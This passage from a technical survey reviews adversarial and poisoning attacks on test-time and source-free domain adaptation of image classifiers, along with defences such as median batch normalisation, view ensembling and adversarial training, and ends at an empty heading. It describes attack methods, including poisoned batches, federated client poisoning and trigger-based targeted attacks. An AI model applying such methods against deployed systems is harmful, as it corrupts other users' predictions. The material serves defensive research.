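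One of the two new attacks uses uncertain poison, which makes the model spread its prediction evenly over all the wrong classes. This produces large gradients when TENT trains the model to be more confident. EATA avoids most of this damage by discarding uncertain inputs before each update. The other attack instead produces confident wrong predictions, spread over many classes so that no single one stands out. It raises EATA's error to 45.2%, so filtering by confidence mostly forces the attacker to switch methods.

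The best-supported protection in the study is averaging the model's weights over time, which CoTTA and ROID both do. A few bad updates then have little effect.

Hiding the current weights helps much less, because the attacker can train a surrogate model to match the probabilities that the service returns for the poisoned images. For TENT, the confident attack causes an error of 54.1% with this surrogate and 56.8% with the true weights. Returning only labels would make the model harder to copy.

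The attack depends heavily on making poisoned images resemble clean ones inside the network. Su and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the feature statistics of the two groups close. Without this penalty, the error falls from 54.1% to 20.2%, barely above the level with no attack. Poisoned images that form a separate cluster in feature space have little effect on the images outside it.

Hoang, Vo and Do (2024) show in *R.I.P* that the way test data are sampled can by itself degrade a model that adapts continually. Their attack requires no knowledge of the model's parameters and does not alter the images, so screening for manipulated pixels would not detect it.

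### Poison that spreads through a server

In federated test-time adaptation, the server combines the clients' changes to the shared model in every round:

$$\theta^{t+1}=\theta^t+\eta\sum_{i}\frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}\,\Delta\theta_i^t$$

Here $\Delta\theta_i^t$ is the change from client $i$ in round $t$, $n_i$ is the size of its data, and $\eta$ scales the step. If a poisoned client has a tenth of the data, its change gets a tenth of the weight in the average. Averaging therefore reduces the poisoned client's influence but spreads it to every other client.

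*FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) applies the ideas of Su and colleagues to this setting. The attacker controls one client and sees only the shared model the server sends out. To predict the next shared model, the attacker calculates how much the model has recently changed per round, subtracts an estimate of their own contribution, and adds the change that a candidate set of poisoned images would cause. The attacker then optimises the images against this predicted model.

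The attacker also keeps the classes balanced and limits the size of the update, so that the update looks normal to the server. The server never receives the images, so it can't screen them. Iftee and colleagues report that compromised clients substantially reduce performance across the system, but the attack assumes that the other clients' average update changes slowly. Clients whose data shift quickly in different directions would be harder to predict.

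### A trigger without a backdoored source model

Most attackers gain little from general damage, and steering a whole class to a wrong label can make that label suspiciously common. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, designed a more selective attack that makes the model assign only images carrying a trigger to the attacker's chosen class. This resembles a backdoor, but the source model is clean, so cleaning it cannot prevent the attack.

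The attacker knows the original model and submits images with small perturbations. The trigger reaches the victims' images separately, for example as a sticker on an object in front of their camera. To prepare the perturbations, the attacker repeatedly splits their own images into three groups that stand in for the victims' images, the attacker's inputs and ordinary users' images. One loss pushes predictions for the victim group, with the trigger added, towards the target class, and another penalises any change in predictions for the ordinary group.

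The gradients for these two goals pointed in opposing directions in 99.9% of the steps, and simply adding the losses lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10-C to 37.7%. Nguyen and Nguyen instead prioritize the attack gradient and limit the influence of the other, which raises the ASR to 91.0%. With a faint wave pattern as the trigger, the ASR against TENT is 89.6% on CIFAR-10-C and 96.8% on ImageNet-C.

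This attack keeps the overall distribution of predicted labels close to normal, so counting the predictions for each class, which can reveal a lost or inflated class, would probably miss it. But the uncertainty of the predictions for ordinary images, and their consistency when the images are cropped or flipped, change about as much as they do when the attacker ignores stealth.

The attack works only when the attacker's and the victim's images are in the same batch, so a service could batch each customer's images separately. Customers would then no longer share batch statistics, although smaller batches give less reliable estimates. If customers still shared a model, its updated weights could also pass harm from one to another.

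| Study | Knowledge of the model | Data the attacker sees or controls | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues | None | Supplies the target images, usually poisoning one whole class | Send triggered images to one class |
| Wu and colleagues | Current weights | Sees the whole batch and adds 2.5% to 20% of it | Change one answer, or cause errors |
| Cong and colleagues | Surrogate trained on similar data | Own inputs, without the answers | Cause errors |
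| Su and colleagues | Original weights | Own inputs and the answers to them | Cause errors |
| Hoang and colleagues | None | Sampling of unaltered test images | Degrade the model over time |
| Iftee and colleagues | Shared model in each round | Own client's inputs and updates | Cause errors at other clients |
| Nguyen and Nguyen | Original weights | Own inputs, plus a trigger that reaches the victims | Send triggered images to one class |

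### Replacing the mean with the median

A few extreme values can move a mean as far as the attacker likes, but they can hardly move a median. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, use this to protect batch normalisation. For the values $z$ of a channel, they compute

$$\eta=\mathrm{median}(z), \qquad \rho^2=\mathrm{mean}\big((z-\eta)^2\big)$$

and use these in place of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$. They prove that the median stays within a bounded distance of its honest value as long as fewer than half of the values are malicious. In the example with 190 ordinary and 10 malicious images, and normally distributed values, the median moves by about 0.07, whereas the mean moved by 1.

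However, the proof covers only the centre. The spread $\rho^2$ is still a mean, so one extreme value can inflate it without limit. In the example, $\rho$ is about 4.6, and the ordinary value of 2 becomes 0.4 after normalisation, which is better than 0.2 but still far from 2. Park and colleagues also tried using a median for the spread, which gave a strong defence but reduced accuracy too much.

MedBN worked well against the attack of Wu and colleagues. With 20 malicious images in a batch of 200 on ImageNet-C, the ASR against TeBN fell from 97.8% to 0.4%. On CIFAR-10-C, with 40 malicious images, it fell from 83.9% to 19.2%. MedBN adds no training and works with any method that uses batch statistics. Without an attack, MedBN raises TeBN's error by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10-C and by 2.9 points on ImageNet-C.

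MedBN gives less protection against general damage. When every CIFAR-10-C batch contained malicious images, TENT's error was 35.7% with ordinary normalisation and 25.8% with MedBN, while TeBN's error without an attack is about 15%. Park and colleagues also confirmed that filtering by confidence is a weak defence. Malicious images made up 20% of each batch before filtering and at least 15% afterwards, because the model was confident about most of them.

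Nguyen and Nguyen's attack still succeeds about 80% of the time against MedBN. They attribute this to computing gradients through the original network, with ordinary normalisation, rather than through MedBN. An attacker who optimises through MedBN gets little gradient information, because changing a value that is not the median does not move the median. Some of MedBN's earlier success may therefore reflect the difficulty of attacking it directly. The attack may also succeed because MedBN leaves the spread unprotected, though nobody seems to have tested that.

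Weight averaging was a more effective defence. With CoTTA, which averages weights, the same attack's success rate fell to about 13%. It rose back to about 41% when the attacker also blurred, cropped and flipped the malicious images, even though the attacker had not optimised them against CoTTA. These changes made the images' effect on the weights more consistent, so it survived the averaging.

### Pooling several views of each image

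Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, propose a wrapper called SAFER. It makes four randomly altered copies of each image, always with some smoothing, since smoothing weakens adversarial perturbations. It then compares the features of the five views. The reliability of view $v$ is its average agreement with the others:

$$r_v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u\neq v}\ \frac{1}{dB}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\tilde z^{(v)}_{b,k}\,\tilde z^{(u)}_{b,k}$$

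Here $N=4$ is the number of copies, $B$ the batch size, $d$ the number of features, and $\tilde z$ a feature after standardisation across the batch. SAFER discards the least reliable view, averages the predictions of the others with weights proportional to $r_v$, and passes the result to TENT or another method.

The table shows average accuracy on PACS when an attacker perturbs none, half or all of the images.

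| Accuracy (%) | None | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 85.4 | 53.1 | 27.8 |
| TENT with JPEG compression | 84.6 | 80.1 | 75.8 |
| TENT with a plain average of the views | 84.3 | 80.4 | 76.8 |
| TENT with SAFER | 84.6 | 80.8 | 79.8 |

SAFER's advantage over JPEG compression is 4 points when all images are perturbed and less than a point when half are. SAFER needs five passes through the network for each image, compared with one for compression. It can also reduce accuracy on clean data by more than these averages. On Office-Home's art images, it lowered TENT's clean accuracy from 56.4% to 51.2%.

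Unlike in the attacks described so far, accuracy in these tests includes the perturbed images themselves. If perturbed images did no harm to the others, TENT's accuracy with half the images perturbed should be about 56.6%, midway between 85.4% with none perturbed and 27.8% with all perturbed. The measured accuracy is 53.1%, only 3.5 points lower. Most of the damage is therefore to the perturbed images, and SAFER's results mainly show protection against ordinary adversarial examples. They provide little evidence on whether SAFER would protect one user's clean images from another user's malicious ones.

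The comparison with MedBN has the same limitation. When Koziak and Guo perturbed every image, MedBN did no better than TENT on most PACS domains. But MedBN can work only when most images in a batch are unperturbed, so this test could not show how well it works under that condition.

As the formula is written, $r_v$ averages over the whole batch, so if half the images are perturbed, SAFER keeps or discards the original view for every image, including the clean ones. $r_v$ is also another quantity that every image in the batch can influence.

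Koziak and Guo prepared their attacks on a separate surrogate model. SAFER withstood a stronger set of attacks prepared the same way, but collapsed when the attacker knew about the defence and optimised the perturbations over its random alterations.

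## Training for adversarial robustness with only the source model

SAFER tries to clean up a fragile model's inputs. Adversarial training changes the model itself, by training it on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. With $S(x)$ for the images within the permitted distance of $x$, the goal is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta,x',y)\Big]$$

Adversarial training uses the true label $y$ both to search for the perturbation that most increases the loss and to train the model to predict $y$ despite that perturbation. Lo and Patel (2022), in *Exploring Adversarially Robust Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, point out that this requirement limits adversarial training in an unlabelled target domain. A pseudo-label can replace $y$, but many pseudo-labels are wrong.

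Suppose an image of a mug has the pseudo-label "bucket". The attack pushes the image away from "bucket", perhaps towards "mug", and the training step then teaches the model to call it a bucket. The misdirected attack seems to do little harm. In *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared training perturbations computed from pseudo-labels with those computed from true labels, and accuracy under attack on Office-Home was 66.6% and 66.8% respectively. Training on the wrong label is the more serious problem. *Toward Improving Robustness and Accuracy in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* attributes losses in both robustness and accuracy to noisy pseudo-labels.

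### SHOT without a defence

Agarwal and colleagues presented the main study of this problem without source data at the computer-vision conference WACV in January 2022. They attacked adapted models using 20-step PGD with a radius of 4/255. On Office-Home, SHOT classified 65.8% of clean test images correctly and 0.3% of attacked ones. On Office, its accuracy fell from 87.6% to zero.

Sheng and colleagues computed their attack on the source model, with the same radius but only seven steps, and it reduced SHOT's accuracy on Office-Home to 13.7%. An attacker who can compute gradients on the adapted model can reduce accuracy to almost zero.

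### The two-model handover

The user could ask the provider for a source model that is already robust, but adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and a less accurate model gives worse pseudo-labels. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose that the provider supply two models, a standard one to generate the pseudo-labels and a robust one to deploy.

1. The provider trains the standard model on ordinary source images and the robust model on PGD examples. The robust model starts from ImageNet weights that are themselves the product of adversarial training.
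2. The user adapts the standard model to the target images with SHOT and one extra loss.
3. The user labels every target image with the adapted standard model.
4. The user trains the robust model's encoder on the target images, with its classifier frozen. For each batch, PGD perturbs the images to increase the robust model's loss on the labels from step 3.
5. The user deploys the robust model and discards the standard one.

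Steps 2 and 4 use the same four-part loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{ent}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{div}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{pseudo}+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{con},\qquad \alpha=1.0,\ \beta=0.3,\ \gamma=0.2$$

The first three parts are SHOT's entropy, diversity and pseudo-label losses, with SHOT's weights. The fourth is a contrastive loss, which compares images in pairs. Let $D$ be the distance between the two feature vectors, $m$ a fixed margin, and $s=1$ if the images have the same pseudo-label and 0 otherwise:

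$$\mathcal{L}_{con}=\tfrac12\Big[s\,D^2+(1-s)\max(0,\,m-D)^2\Big]$$

With a margin of 2, two images at a distance of 1.5 add 1.125 to the loss if they share a label, and training pulls them together. If their labels differ, they add 0.125, and training pushes them apart until the distance reaches 2. Wider gaps between classes should make it harder for a small perturbation to move an image from one class to another.

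Agarwal and colleagues apply this loss to all 2,016 pairs in a batch of 64. If the classes are equally common, about 288 of these pairs share a class on PACS, which has seven classes, but only about 31 do on Office-Home. Agarwal and colleagues say that the perturbed images enter the entropy and diversity losses, but don't make clear whether the other two losses use perturbed or clean images.

Step 4 takes about 21 gradient passes per image in each of ten epochs, or about 210 per image in total, roughly half as many as AdaptGuard takes.

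### One source model or two

Agarwal and colleagues also tested cases where the provider supplies only one model. With only the robust model, the user generates the pseudo-labels from that same model. With only the standard model, the user adapts it to get the pseudo-labels, then trains a new network on adversarial target images. This network starts from the robust ImageNet weights, with a randomly initialised classifier.

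The table gives clean accuracy first and attacked accuracy second.

| Clean / attacked accuracy (%) | Office | Office-Home | PACS | VisDA-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHOT, no defence | 87.6 / 0.0 | 65.8 / 0.3 | 57.0 / 0.0 | 79.0 / 0.3 |
| SHOT from a robust source model | 73.1 / 67.9 | 53.1 / 46.1 | 57.3 / 50.5 | 34.3 / 25.0 |
| New method, robust model only | 76.4 / 72.8 | 59.2 / 52.4 | 72.7 / 66.5 | 63.6 / 51.4 |
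| New method, standard model only | 85.7 / 81.2 | 62.7 / 55.4 | 89.4 / 84.6 | 75.8 / 66.7 |
| New method, both models | 87.0 / 83.5 | 65.1 / 58.0 | 83.6 / 76.9 | 74.9 / 65.0 |

On Office-Home, using both models gives 58.0% accuracy under attack, about 12 points more than SHOT starting from a robust source model. Clean accuracy is less than a point lower than with undefended SHOT.

The new method raises attacked accuracy mainly by making the model better at the task. When SHOT starts from a robust source model, it never trains on adversarial target images, but its attacked accuracy on Office-Home is still 87% of its clean accuracy, compared with 89% when both models are used. Most of the robustness therefore survives ordinary adaptation.

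The VisDA-C averages obscure near-total failure on the knife class. Agarwal and colleagues report 1.4% accuracy for knives on clean images and 0.5% under attack with only the standard model, and 3.0% and 1.1% with both models. SHOT reached 94.9% for knives in its original experiments.

### Why the standard model alone sometimes does better

Using both a standard and a robust source model works best on Office and Office-Home, but the standard model alone works better on PACS and VisDA-C, which have far fewer classes. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this difference to the number of classes. With only the standard model, the new network learns the task entirely from pseudo-labels, which are more often wrong when there are many classes. A robust source model gives the network another source of knowledge about the task.

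To test this, they reduced Office-Home to 32 and then 10 classes. With 10 classes, the standard model alone averaged 89.0% under attack and the two models together averaged 88.7%, so the 2.6-point advantage of using both had disappeared, as the explanation predicts. The standard model's 0.3-point lead means little, since each option won five of the twelve tasks and tied on the other two.

The number of classes does not explain the gap of almost 8 points on PACS. Grouping the twelve PACS tasks by the role of the Sketch domain shows where it comes from:

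| Attacked accuracy on PACS (%) | Sketch is the source | Sketch is the target | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust model only | 20.4 | 76.7 | 84.4 |
| Standard model only | 76.0 | 85.0 | 88.8 |
| Both models | 45.1 | 87.0 | 87.8 |
| Both models, no adversarial target images | 73.9 | 21.2 | 85.5 |

The whole gap comes from the three tasks with Sketch as the source. On the other nine, both options average 87.5%. A more likely explanation is that a robust model trained on sketches is a poor starting point for learning photographs and paintings, while the robust ImageNet weights were trained on photographs.

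The last row, from the ablation study, fits this explanation. When the source is Sketch, leaving out the adversarial target images raises accuracy under attack by 29 points. A model that can't yet classify the target images may learn little from perturbed versions of them. Sheng and colleagues gradually increased the perturbation size in AdaptGuard for this reason, and the same schedule might help here.

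When the target is Sketch, the adversarial images are essential and add 66 points. When neither domain is Sketch, they add only about 2.

The name "standard model only" is also slightly misleading, because the user still needs ImageNet weights from adversarial training. *TAROT* (2025), which studies robust adaptation with source data, reports that starting from a robust pre-trained model is notably more effective. AdaptGuard, by contrast, needs no robust pre-trained model.

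For a user who distrusts the provider, the standard-only option should remove an ordinary backdoor, because the deployed network contains none of the provider's weights and learns only from pseudo-labels on clean images, much like a distilled student. Agarwal and colleagues do not discuss this advantage. The two-model handover starts from the provider's robust network and would inherit a backdoor in it. Neither option seems to have been tested with a backdoored source model.

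### What the ablation measures

Agarwal and colleagues removed one component at a time from the two-model method on PACS:

| Removed component | Attacked accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 76.9 |
| Diversity loss | 73.6 |
| Adversarial target images | 66.5 |
| Entropy loss | 62.2 |
| Pseudo-label loss, robust model only | 54.5 |
| Contrastive loss | 50.8 |

The contrastive loss has the largest effect, though raising its weight $\gamma$ from 0.2 to 0.5 changes the average by only half a point. PACS is the only dataset in the study where undefended SHOT adapts badly, with 57.0% clean accuracy. The contrastive loss may therefore be improving adaptation on PACS more than adding robustness, and the ablation doesn't show how much it would help on Office-Home.

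One result for the version trained without the diversity loss looks wrong. On Art→Photo, this version scores 99.7% under attack, higher than the full method's 99.1% on clean images. Either the row lists clean accuracies by mistake, or PGD failed to attack this model.

In a separate experiment on Office, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the pseudo-labels with labels of known accuracy. Labels that were 50%, 70% and 90% correct gave accuracies under attack of 75.9%, 82.4% and 86.8%. The model can be more accurate under attack than its training labels if the wrong labels are scattered at random, because the correct label can still be the most common one in each cluster. Errors in real pseudo-labels, however, tend to affect whole groups of images. SHOT's clean accuracy of 87.6% suggests that the real labels were nearly 90% correct, but the method reached only 83.5% under attack with them.

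### How a weak attack overstates robustness

Agarwal and colleagues measured all their accuracies under attack with a single attack at a single radius, the same attack they used in training. These accuracies are therefore only upper bounds on accuracy against the worst permitted perturbation, and a weaker attack gives a looser bound.

Combining attacks gives a tighter upper limit on the model's robust accuracy. Suppose one attack fools the model on 42 of 100 images and another on 40, with 25 images in common. Accuracy is 58% under the first attack and 60% under the second, but only 43% against an attacker who tries both.

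AutoAttack is a standard test suite for adversarial robustness. Huang and colleagues list its four parts as AutoPGD, DLR, FAB and Square. AutoPGD adjusts its own step size, DLR replaces the usual loss, FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction, and Square searches at random without gradients.

The different loss matters because PGD can stall on a very confident model. The cross-entropy loss changes with the score $z_k$ of class $k$ at the rate

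$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}=p_k-\mathbb{1}[k=y]$$

If the model gives the correct class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, every one of these rates is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The image may still be easy to attack. SHOT's entropy loss pushes models towards this kind of confidence. The DLR loss avoids the problem by dividing one difference between scores by another:

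$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{k\neq y}z_k}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 100 makes the model look far more certain but leaves this ratio unchanged.

Huang and colleagues ran both tests on models adapted with CDAN, a method that uses source data. With ordinary adversarial training added, such a model averaged 51.4% on Office-Home under PGD but only 27.6% under AutoAttack. Their PGD results also contain two signs of a weak attack:

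- The undefended model still scored 38.5%, although a competent attack should bring an undefended model close to zero.
- On Art→Clipart, the adversarially trained model scored 46.3% under attack and 43.0% on clean images. An attacker who left the images alone would have done more damage.

Agarwal and colleagues' attack passes both checks in their main results. Undefended SHOT falls to 0.3% accuracy or less on every dataset, and attacked accuracy is always below clean accuracy. AutoAttack may also add little to a well-configured PGD attack. *DART* (2024) provides a common testbed for robust adaptation with source data. In its experiments, undefended models fell to about zero accuracy, and AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of models adversarially trained on the source by only about a point more than PGD did.

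The step size is a reason for doubt, though. Agarwal and colleagues give a relative step size of 0.1/0.03, which would make each step 3.3 times the radius. Each step would then move any pixel with a nonzero gradient to the edge of its allowed range, so the attack could not make finer adjustments. If 0.1/0.03 is a misprint for 0.01/0.3, 20 steps could move a pixel by at most two-thirds of the radius. Either setting could miss perturbations that a better attack would find.

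The 58.0% on Office-Home is therefore an upper limit, and the true figure could be anywhere from one point to many points lower. Running AutoAttack on the adapted models would show how much lower it is, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

Agarwal and colleagues chose models using a tenth of the target images, which they had set aside for validation. It is also unclear whether they used the labels of these images, which a real user would not have.

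### Source-free methods since 2022

*Robust Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Fundus Image Segmentation* (Li, Zhou and Yang, 2023) applied the two-model handover to photographs of the retina. The paper's model outlines the optic disc and the smaller optic cup inside it. Li, Zhou and Yang score it with the Dice coefficient, which is 100% when the predicted and true regions match exactly and 0% when they do not overlap.

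On images from a domain that the model had not adapted to, the Dice score for the cup under attack was 46.5% when Li and colleagues started from a standard source model, 72.3% from a robust one and 71.1% with both. The attack, again PGD with 20 steps and a radius of 4/255, was a weak test on some of the data. On the Drishti-GS images, it lowered the disc score of DPL, an adaptation method with no defence, only from 96.4% to 93.0%. Li and colleagues name the burden of training two source models as a limitation.

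The most direct recent attempt to avoid a robust source model is a workshop paper from February 2026. Bianchettin, Rossolini and Buttazzo, in *Robust Domain Adaptation through Teacher-Guided Adversarial Training*, propose TgRA, which needs no source data, labels or robust model. The user keeps a frozen copy of the inherited model as a teacher $g$ and trains another copy $f$:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{KL}\big(g(x)\,\|\,f(x)\big)+\beta\max_{\hat x\in S(x)}D_{KL}\big(g(x)\,\|\,f(\hat x)\big)\Big]$$

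The model is trained to match the teacher's prediction $g(x)$ for the clean image, both on that image and on its perturbed copy. TRADES-U, the alternative in the comparison, replaces $g(x)$ with $f(x)$ in the second term, so the model's prediction on the perturbed copy has to match its own prediction on the clean image. If those predictions are poor at the start of training, they are an unreliable reference.

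The test data are CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and colour changes. The table shows the results at the strongest of these corruptions, with an attack radius of 8/255. PGN is an attack designed to transfer between models.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | PGD | PGN | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TgRA, $\beta=6$ | 64.2 | 33.2 | 37.8 | 35.5 |
| TgRA, $\beta=12$ | 63.2 | 34.2 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| TRADES-U, $\beta=6$ | 56.6 | 26.7 | 28.6 | 27.9 |
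| TRADES-U, $\beta=12$ | 46.7 | 23.3 | 24.0 | 23.7 |

TgRA is better in every column and much less sensitive to $\beta$. PGD also does more damage than Square, which uses no gradients. This suggests that the robustness doesn't come only from hidden gradients, since a model that relied on hiding them would tend to resist PGD and fail against Square. Bianchettin and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, and the shift to corrupted photographs is much smaller than the shift from photographs to sketches.

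TgRA uses nearly the same loss as AdaptGuard, but keeps the teacher fixed and starts from the inherited weights instead of ImageNet weights. It would therefore probably not remove a backdoor.

Huang and colleagues use a similar method to make a frozen, already adapted model robust. The method's first stage uses source data, but the second needs only the adapted model and unlabelled target images, so a user could try the second stage after SHOT.

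Vision-language models such as CLIP have improved clean accuracy in source-free adaptation, but no paper on these methods appears to report attacked accuracy. Tang and colleagues, for example, do not. The CLIP-based method in *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses labelled source data, reaches 69.5% clean and 54.5% attacked accuracy on Office-Home. Its attack radius is only 2/255, half that used by Agarwal and colleagues, so a stronger backbone does not by itself make a model robust.

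Tong et al. (2025), in *On the Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, defend these models without any training. They add random noise to a suspect image and use the result to move the image's features back towards those of a clean image. This raised accuracy under attack by an average of 9.77% over 16 datasets. A defence based on random noise needs testing against an attacker who optimises over the noise, since such an attack defeated SAFER.

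CLIP could also help without being robust itself. The two-model method needs accurate labels for clean images, and CLIP labels everyday objects better than SHOT does. A user could use CLIP to help with the labels in step 3 and still deploy only the robust network. More accurate labels improved robustness in the Office experiment, but nobody seems to have tried combining CLIP with the two-model method.

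## Training for adversarial robustness when labelled source data are available

A team that trained the source model itself normally still has the labelled source images. Other teams may have them because the provider used a public dataset, or because the images are computer renderings that anyone with the 3D models can reproduce. With these images, a team can train on correct source labels during adaptation instead of relying on pseudo-labels alone, and it can measure the distance between the source and target domains in feature space. It is also less exposed to a dishonest provider, but someone could still have poisoned the source images, and nobody seems to have tested the methods below against a backdoor.

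Zhang, Zhou and Zhang (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Adaption to Adversarial Attacks*, ran the first benchmark of attacks on adapted models. They attacked DAN, DANN and CDAN, three methods that align source and target features, and computed the perturbations from pseudo-labels. In most cases, the models lost less than 10% of their accuracy under perturbations of 0.01, or about 2.5/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The losses were probably small because the attack was weak. In a later test, 20 steps of PGD with a radius of 2/255 reduced DANN's accuracy on Office-Home to 1.5%.

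### A bound on the robust target error

*DART* derives an upper limit on the error on attacked target images from a theorem that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010 for unattacked images. For a classifier $h$ with two classes, the older theorem states

$$L_T(h)\ \le\ L_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d(S,T)+\gamma(S,T),\qquad \gamma(S,T)=\min_{h^*}\big[L_S(h^*)+L_T(h^*)\big]$$

Here $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the error rates on source and target. The divergence $d$ is twice the largest possible difference between how often two classifiers of the same family disagree on source and how often they disagree on target. The last term, $\gamma$, is the combined error of the best single classifier for both domains.

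The theorem follows from adding up three facts. On the target, $h$ is wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. They disagree at most $\tfrac12 d$ more often on the target than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

Now let an attacker move every target image within the permitted range. This creates a perturbed target domain $\tilde T$ with the same labels, and the robust error is the error on the worst such domain. The theorem holds for each $\tilde T$, so it holds for the worst one. For samples of $n$ images from each domain, DART states the result as

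$$L_T^{rob}(h)\ \le\ L_S(h)+\sup_{\tilde T}\big[\,d(S,\tilde T)+2\gamma(S,\tilde T)\,\big]+\epsilon$$

The coefficients of $d$ and $\gamma$ are twice as large as before because the final step of the proof is loose. The extra term $\epsilon$ accounts for the difference between the sample and the full distribution.

Training can lower the source error, since the source has labels. It can also lower the divergence, by changing the encoder so that source and perturbed target images have similar features. $\gamma$ depends on target labels, so training cannot measure it. Researchers usually assume that $\gamma$ is small, but DART points out that it may be larger when the target images are attacked.

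There are several reasons why the total may be too large to be of use:

- If two classifiers disagree on 75% of source images and 25% of perturbed target images, $d$ is 1 and the bound is already at 100%.
- Lowering $d$ can raise $\gamma$ when the class shares differ, as Tan and colleagues pointed out. Suppose half of the source images but only a fifth of the target images belong to one class. If the encoder makes the two domains indistinguishable, any classifier built on it assigns the same share of images to that class in both, so its two error rates add up to at least 30%.
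- $\epsilon$ grows with the flexibility of the model family. For a network with millions of weights and a few thousand images, it is almost certainly above 1.

The bound can therefore guide the choice of what to train on, but it does not guarantee anything about a finished model. Newer theory refines the bound's terms. *TAROT* (2025) uses a divergence that holds the current model $f$ fixed and searches for a classifier $f'$ that disagrees with $f$ often on perturbed target images but rarely on clean source images, so the search is over one classifier instead of two. Huang and colleagues separate the clean target error from the adversarial target error, which justifies adapting the model first, by any method, and then training it for robustness.

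### From the bound to a training method

DART turns the bound into a loss by replacing the unknown best classifier with the current model. Since $\gamma$ is a minimum, the current model's own errors can only be larger, and

$$L_T^{rob}(h)\ \le\ 3L_S(h)+\sup_{\tilde T}\big[\,d(S,\tilde T)+2L_{\tilde T}(h)\,\big]+\epsilon$$

The price of this step is high. The term $L_{\tilde T}(h)$, at its worst, is the robust target error on the sample, so the quantity on the left now also appears on the right with a factor of two. The inequality would hold even without the source error and the divergence. It still motivates the training objective, in which $g$ is the encoder, $f$ the classifier and $\hat y$ the pseudo-labels:

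$$\min_{g,f}\ \Big(L(f\circ g;S)+\sup_{\tilde T}\big[\lambda_1\,\Omega(S,\tilde T,g)+\lambda_2\,L(f\circ g;\tilde T,\hat y)\big]\Big)$$

$\Omega$ is a practical proxy for the divergence. By default it comes from DANN, which trains a second classifier to distinguish source features from target features and trains the encoder to produce features that the classifier cannot tell apart.

1. Adapt the network with DANN and use it to pseudo-label the target images.
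2. For each batch, use PGD to perturb the target images so that they become both harder to classify and easier to tell apart from the source.
3. Update the network to classify the source images and the perturbed target images correctly while making the two domains look alike.
4. At intervals, check the clean target accuracy. If it has improved, relabel the target images with the current model.

Step 4 needs a measure of target accuracy. In the experiments, this came from a labelled validation set containing a fifth of the target images (a tenth on VisDA). The same labels were also used to pick the best of 20 random settings for each method (10 on VisDA). For Office-Home's art images, the validation set would contain about 485 labelled images, or seven per class, which many teams would not have. The paper acknowledges that its results are an upper limit for teams without such labels.

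### What 46 pairs of domains show

DART's testbed, DomainRobust, covers 46 source-target pairs and 11 variants of seven methods. The pairs come from Office-Home, PACS, VisDA in both directions and five digit datasets. Training uses five PGD steps and a perturbation radius of 2/255. The tests use 20-step PGD and AutoAttack at the same radius, and both attacks have full access to the model. Everything was repeated three times, for a total of 29,700 trained models.

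| Clean / AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Digits | Office-Home | PACS | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN, no defence | 69.9 / 53.4 | 57.4 / 0.4 | 81.1 / 3.6 | 73.0 / 0.0 |
| Adversarial training on source images only | 71.5 / 61.7 | 49.7 / 29.9 | 65.7 / 47.0 | 36.2 / 28.5 |
| TRADES on pseudo-labelled target images | 73.9 / 69.4 | 53.0 / 40.6 | 82.7 / 71.1 | 76.6 / 69.1 |
| ARTUDA | 74.3 / 70.3 | 54.6 / 37.1 | 74.6 / 58.1 | 58.9 / 46.2 |
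| DART with clean source images | 78.3 / 74.4 | 56.4 / 39.6 | 85.5 / 72.6 | 78.4 / 71.3 |
| DART with attacked source images | 77.8 / 73.9 | 55.6 / 41.6 | 84.4 / 72.2 | 77.6 / 70.6 |

Robustness learned on the source transfers poorly to the target. On VisDA, adversarial training on source images alone reaches 28.5% accuracy under attack, while TRADES on pseudo-labelled target images reaches 69.1%.

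DART ranks first under AutoAttack on 35 of the 46 pairs, but its lead over pseudo-labelled TRADES is small. With attacked source images, the lead is 1.0 to 1.5 points on the three object benchmarks and 4.5 points on the digits. Clean accuracy on the digits also rises by 3.9 points, so most of the lead there comes from better classification overall.

DART's ablation covers three pairs: house numbers to handwritten digits (SVHN→MNIST), synthetic digits to handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds (SYN→MNIST-M), and photographs to sketches.

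| AutoAttack accuracy (%) | SVHN→MNIST | SYN→MNIST-M | Photo→Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART, clean source | 98.2 | 66.5 | 79.5 |
| Without the divergence term | 90.8 | 44.8 | 76.1 |
| Without the pseudo-label term | 81.2 | 53.3 | 60.6 |
| With the first pseudo-labels throughout | 85.1 | 55.5 | 75.4 |
| TRADES with DART's label updates | 96.6 | 63.1 | 76.1 |

The pseudo-label term matters most on two of the three pairs, and the divergence term matters most on the third. Updating the pseudo-labels adds 4 to 13 points, and TRADES with the same updates comes within 3.4 points of DART on every pair. Much of DART's strength therefore comes from better pseudo-labels. These tests used labelled target images to decide when to update them.

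### Which variants of adversarial training failed

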